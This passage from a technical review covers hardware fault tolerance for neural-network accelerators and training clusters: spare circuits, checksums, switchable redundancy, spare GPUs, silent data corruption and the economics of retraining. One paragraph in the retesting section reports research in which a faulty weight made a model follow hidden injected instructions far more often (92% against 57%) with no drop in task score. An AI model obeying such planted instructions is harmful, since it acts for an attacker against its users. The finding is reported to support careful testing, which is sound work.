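HyCA, which Liu, Chu and colleagues propose instead, puts 32 spare multipliers in a separate circuit that can stand in for a faulty unit anywhere in the array. The array runs as usual, faulty units included, while small memories keep a copy of recent inputs and weights. A normal unit adds one product to its sum per cycle. The spare circuit multiplies 32 pairs of numbers at once and adds up the products, so it does 32 cycles of a faulty unit's work in one. This lets it redo the work of 32 faulty units in turn and overwrite their wrong results. The network runs at full speed, with exact results, if at most 32 of the array's 1,024 units (3.1%) are faulty.

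Beyond that limit, the chip removes some columns and uses the spare circuit to keep as many others as possible. With 6% of units faulty, HyCA was up to nine times as fast as an array with one spare per row.

*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) puts HyCA's added area at under 3%. The bypass paths that pruning needs add 9%, but HyCA's percentage is relative to a chip that includes 768 kilobytes of memory, which makes any addition a smaller share of the total. The paper also describes FSA, a similar design that feeds the missing partial sums back into the array. FSA is estimated to need 3.1% more area and up to 20% more time, based on a model rather than a finished circuit.

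Both designs need a fault map. HyCA can make its own in 1,056 cycles by using part of its spare circuit to check the array's units one by one. A single scan can miss a fault that acts only occasionally, and a soft error may be gone before the scan reaches it. Retraining tolerates far more faults than HyCA. The speech network of Zhang and colleagues lost only 0.1% accuracy with half the units bypassed. But when no more than 3.1% of units are faulty, HyCA loses no accuracy and needs no training.

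### Checking a matrix product

A checksum reveals a wrong matrix product by computing its row or column totals in two ways. Take the weights from the first 2 × 2 example, 2 and 1 for output y₁ and −1 and 3 for y₂, with two inputs, (4, 5) and (1, 2). The correct products are:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| y₂ | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Column total | 24 | 9 | |

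The row totals also follow from adding the inputs first. Their sum is (5, 7), and multiplying it by the weights gives 2 × 5 + 1 × 7 = 17 and −1 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 16. In general,

(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 is a column of ones. Adding the weights first gives the column totals in the same way.

If a fault turns 13 into 77, the totals for the first row and first column are both 64 too high. The chip can use them to locate the wrong number and subtract 64. A broken adder in a weight-stationary array would make y₁ wrong for both inputs. The column totals would still give the size of each error, because only one row would be wrong. If y₂ were wrong too, the column totals would give only the combined error for each input.

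For matrices of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, the product takes a billion multiplications and the row check adds a million, or 0.1%. Measured slowdowns are larger because the processor also has to add up the totals and save data for later verification. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured an average slowdown of 1.61% with row checks and 2.35% with row and column checks. Both figures include a second kind of check, described below.

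In 16-bit floating point, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on a sound processor, which can hide a real error. Lei and colleagues add up the results while they are still in 32-bit form. This detected nearly all injected errors as small as the typical rounding difference, whereas adding up the 16-bit results missed errors until they were about 10,000 times larger. An 8-bit accelerator with 32-bit integer sums avoids the problem because its sums are exact.

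Checksums need no fault map and work for permanent faults, soft errors and timing errors. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an overclocked FPGA accelerator that used them to catch timing errors and gained up to 60% in speed. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that checksums do not easily cover non-linear steps such as activation functions.

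### Redundancy that can be switched off

Safe-NEureka, an accelerator for satellites, limits the overhead of redundancy by using it only for critical tasks. A satellite needs correct results to avoid a collision but can tolerate an occasional error when it filters out cloudy photographs.

The accelerator has two identical halves. In redundancy mode, both do the same work one cycle apart, so that a single disturbance is unlikely to cause the same error in each. If their results differ, the chip repeats the current block. In performance mode, the halves work on different blocks. The control logic has three copies in both modes, which is practical because it makes up only about 10% of the accelerator.

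These changes increase the accelerator's area by 15%. On a typical convolutional layer, redundancy mode reduced throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%, while performance mode reduced them by 5% and 11%. If a tenth of the work needs redundancy, running time rises by about 14%, but constant redundancy would nearly double it. Tedeschi and colleagues injected 100,000 random faults per test into a simulation of the accelerator's gates. The share that caused a failure fell from about 7% to between 0.20% and 0.25%.

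Repeating the work does not help against a permanent fault, because the two halves would disagree again every time the fault acted.

### Spare processors

Large training clusters replace whole processors that fail. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of graphics processors. In October 2026, more than 11% of them had failed or stood idle, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian account of a story in The Register. The processors are in groups of 72, with 64 in use and eight on standby. Those eight are 11.1% of the group, so most of the idle processors are probably not faulty.

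When a processor fails during training, a spare takes over immediately, but training still has to return to its last saved state. Meta also trains several copies of the model in parallel, so a failure stops only one of them. Over about a year, these and other measures reduced interruptions from roughly 1,000 to 11 a day per 8,000 processors. Interruptions include almost any problem that forces training back to a saved state, so few of them may involve a broken chip.

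*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own account, reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while training a recent model, and later one per 54,000. Both rates work out to about four a day per 8,000 processors, so the figure of 11 may describe an earlier period. Even at the better rate, a job on 100,000 processors would stop about every half hour.

Retraining could not replace these spares. The cluster has more than 600,000 fast links, and a neural network cannot learn to use a processor that has lost its connection.

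### Silent errors in language-model training

A spare processor helps only once someone knows which processor to replace, and silent errors don't show which one is faulty. Lei and colleagues describe ByteDance's system for detecting these errors, which found 18 incidents on 13 faulty processors over 35 million GPU-hours of training. At that rate, a job on 10,000 processors would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

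To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. The system reduces both versions to short fingerprints and compares them, since they must match exactly on a sound processor. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and related warnings found the other six, although the system applied them to only a sample of the calculations. Sampling kept the total slowdown to 0.86%. After confirming an error, operators remove the processor and restart from the last saved state.

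All the faults were permanent, but they caused errors irregularly. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty processor, and only one run went wrong. Another processor passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found two of the eight faulty processors, while the new system found all eight. This comparison puts the manufacturer's tests at a disadvantage, because all eight processors had passed screening before entering service.

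In one case, the errors came from the matrix circuit of a single execution unit. Fault-aware pruning addresses local defects like this, but a graphics processor assigns work to its units as it runs, so the faulty unit does not process a fixed set of weights that could be pruned.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective processors at ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use, so a factory fault map would have missed most of them. To find a faulty processor, their system reruns the suspect training step with the same data on two parts of the cluster. It compares the results at the boundaries between groups of layers and removes the machines that ran the group where the results differ. Training resumes within an hour, while engineers identify the exact processor offline. The system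 has handled 40 incidents.

Rerunning a single training step is sometimes enough to recover from a fault. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in matrix instructions while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Faults during gradient computation did the most harm, in some cases raising the gradient's overall size from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. Their program detects harmful updates and repeats the latest step, which limited the damage effectively. However, they tested it on one processor, with far higher error rates than real clusters have. A fault that recurs every time would also corrupt the repeated step.

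### The defences side by side

| Defence | Faults covered | Fault map | One-time cost | Running cost | Chip changes | Best-supported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning and retraining (Zhang and colleagues) | Permanent, in MAC units | Yes | 12 minutes per chip (AlexNet) | None | 9% more area | 0.1% loss with 50% of units faulty (speech) |
| Error injection and clipping (Stutz and colleagues) | Bit errors in weight memory | No | About double the training time, once for all chips | None | None | 93.6% accuracy with 1% of bits flipped |
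| Ranger (Chen and colleagues) | Soft errors | No | About an hour | 2.4% more time | None | Harmful faults down from 14.92% to 0.44% |
| Triple modular redundancy | All types, if only one copy fails | No | None | 200% more computation | Two more copies, plus voters | Exact results |
| Column removal | Permanent | Yes | None | 28% of columns lost (32 × 32 array, 1% faulty) | Circuits to disable columns | Exact results |
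| HyCA (Liu, Chu and colleagues) | Permanent | Yes, can make its own | None | About 0% more time | Under 3% more area | Exact results with up to 3.1% of units faulty |
| Checksums and repeated work (Lei and colleagues) | All types, in the steps checked | No | None | 0.86% with sampling, 2.35% with full checks | None | 18 incidents found in 35 million GPU-hours |
| Safe-NEureka (Tedeschi and colleagues) | Soft errors | No | None | 48% less throughput, or 5% with redundancy off | 15% more area | About 96% fewer failures |
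| Spare processors (ServerNews) | Failure of a whole processor | No | 12.5% more processors | Upkeep of idle spares | None | Interruptions down from 1,000 to 11 a day per 8,000 processors, with other measures |

Only the results for spare processors and for checksums and repeated work come from hardware in everyday service. The rest come from simulations, except that triple modular redundancy and column removal give exact results by design.

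### When retraining pays for itself

Retraining costs money once, while a method that adds computation costs money for as long as the chip runs. Retraining becomes cheaper after a time

t = R / (f × P × c)

where R is the cost of retraining, f is the share of extra computation, P is the chip's power and c is the price of electricity.

This example compares the cost of retraining VGG16 on ImageNet for one epoch, $1.25 at the rate assumed earlier, with the cost of full checksums at 2.35% overhead. The assumptions are that the chip runs day and night, energy use grows in proportion to computation, and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The second row adds a hypothetical $100 for testing the retrained network.

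| One-time cost | 10-watt chip | 1,000-watt chip |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, $1.25 | 4 years | 15 days |
| Retraining and testing, $101.25 | 328 years | 3.3 years |

On a small chip, the time retraining takes to break even depends mainly on whether testing is included. Compared with triple modular redundancy, which adds 200%, retraining would break even on the 10-watt chip in 17 days without testing and in just under four years with it. A camera that runs for one hour a day would need 24 times as long in every case.

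Retraining a large model pays off sooner when many chips share the retrained network. Adapting Phi-3-mini to analog noise would cost about $11,000 at the same hourly rate. Avoiding a 2.35% overhead would recover that cost in about 356 years on a single 1,000-watt chip, but in about 130 days if 1,000 such chips shared the model.

The calculation treats checksums and retraining as equally effective, but they are not. On a chip with a permanent fault, a checksum would detect errors repeatedly, and each correction would add overhead, so retraining would make up for its own overhead sooner. But a retrained network cannot detect the next fault, so an operator may want checksums anyway. HyCA adds almost no running time, so retraining saves little when the spare circuit can handle all the faults.

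### Testing a changed network again

For safety-critical products, the main objection to retraining is that it preserves average accuracy rather than individual answers. If a network and its retrained version are both 95% accurate on 10,000 test images, each makes 500 mistakes. If they share 300 of those mistakes, the retrained network fails on 200 images that the original got right, and the average would be the same even if all 200 showed pedestrians at night.

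In tests by Rubey and colleagues, a faulty weight made a model more vulnerable to hidden instructions without lowering its task score. In the tests set in a workplace chat program, these instructions succeeded 92% of the time, up from 57%. The model had not been retrained, but a check of average accuracy after retraining could miss a similar change.

Liu, Chu and colleagues point out that a network for cars must pass certification tests again after any modification, which is slow and expensive, and that retraining cannot guarantee the original accuracy for every pattern of faults. The objection is strongest when every chip has its own network. Exact repair leaves the network's answers unchanged, so earlier accuracy tests remain valid, but a chip that has lost columns may be too slow to meet a car's deadlines.

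Designers can also combine retraining with hardware protection for the most important calculations. Xu and colleagues did this by repeating only the most fragile layers of their retrained networks. Aphelios, another accelerator that Tedeschi and colleagues describe, duplicates its control logic and recomputes only the most important outputs on a smaller array. This adds 30.6% to the area and 33% to the energy use, far less than tripling all the hardware would. A chip with more faulty units than its spare circuit can handle could similarly recompute the products of the most important weights exactly and bypass the other faulty units, with the network retrained to compensate for the bypassed units.

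Selective protection makes severe errors less likely, but the retrained network still needs certification because its outputs differ from the original network's even when every protected circuit works.
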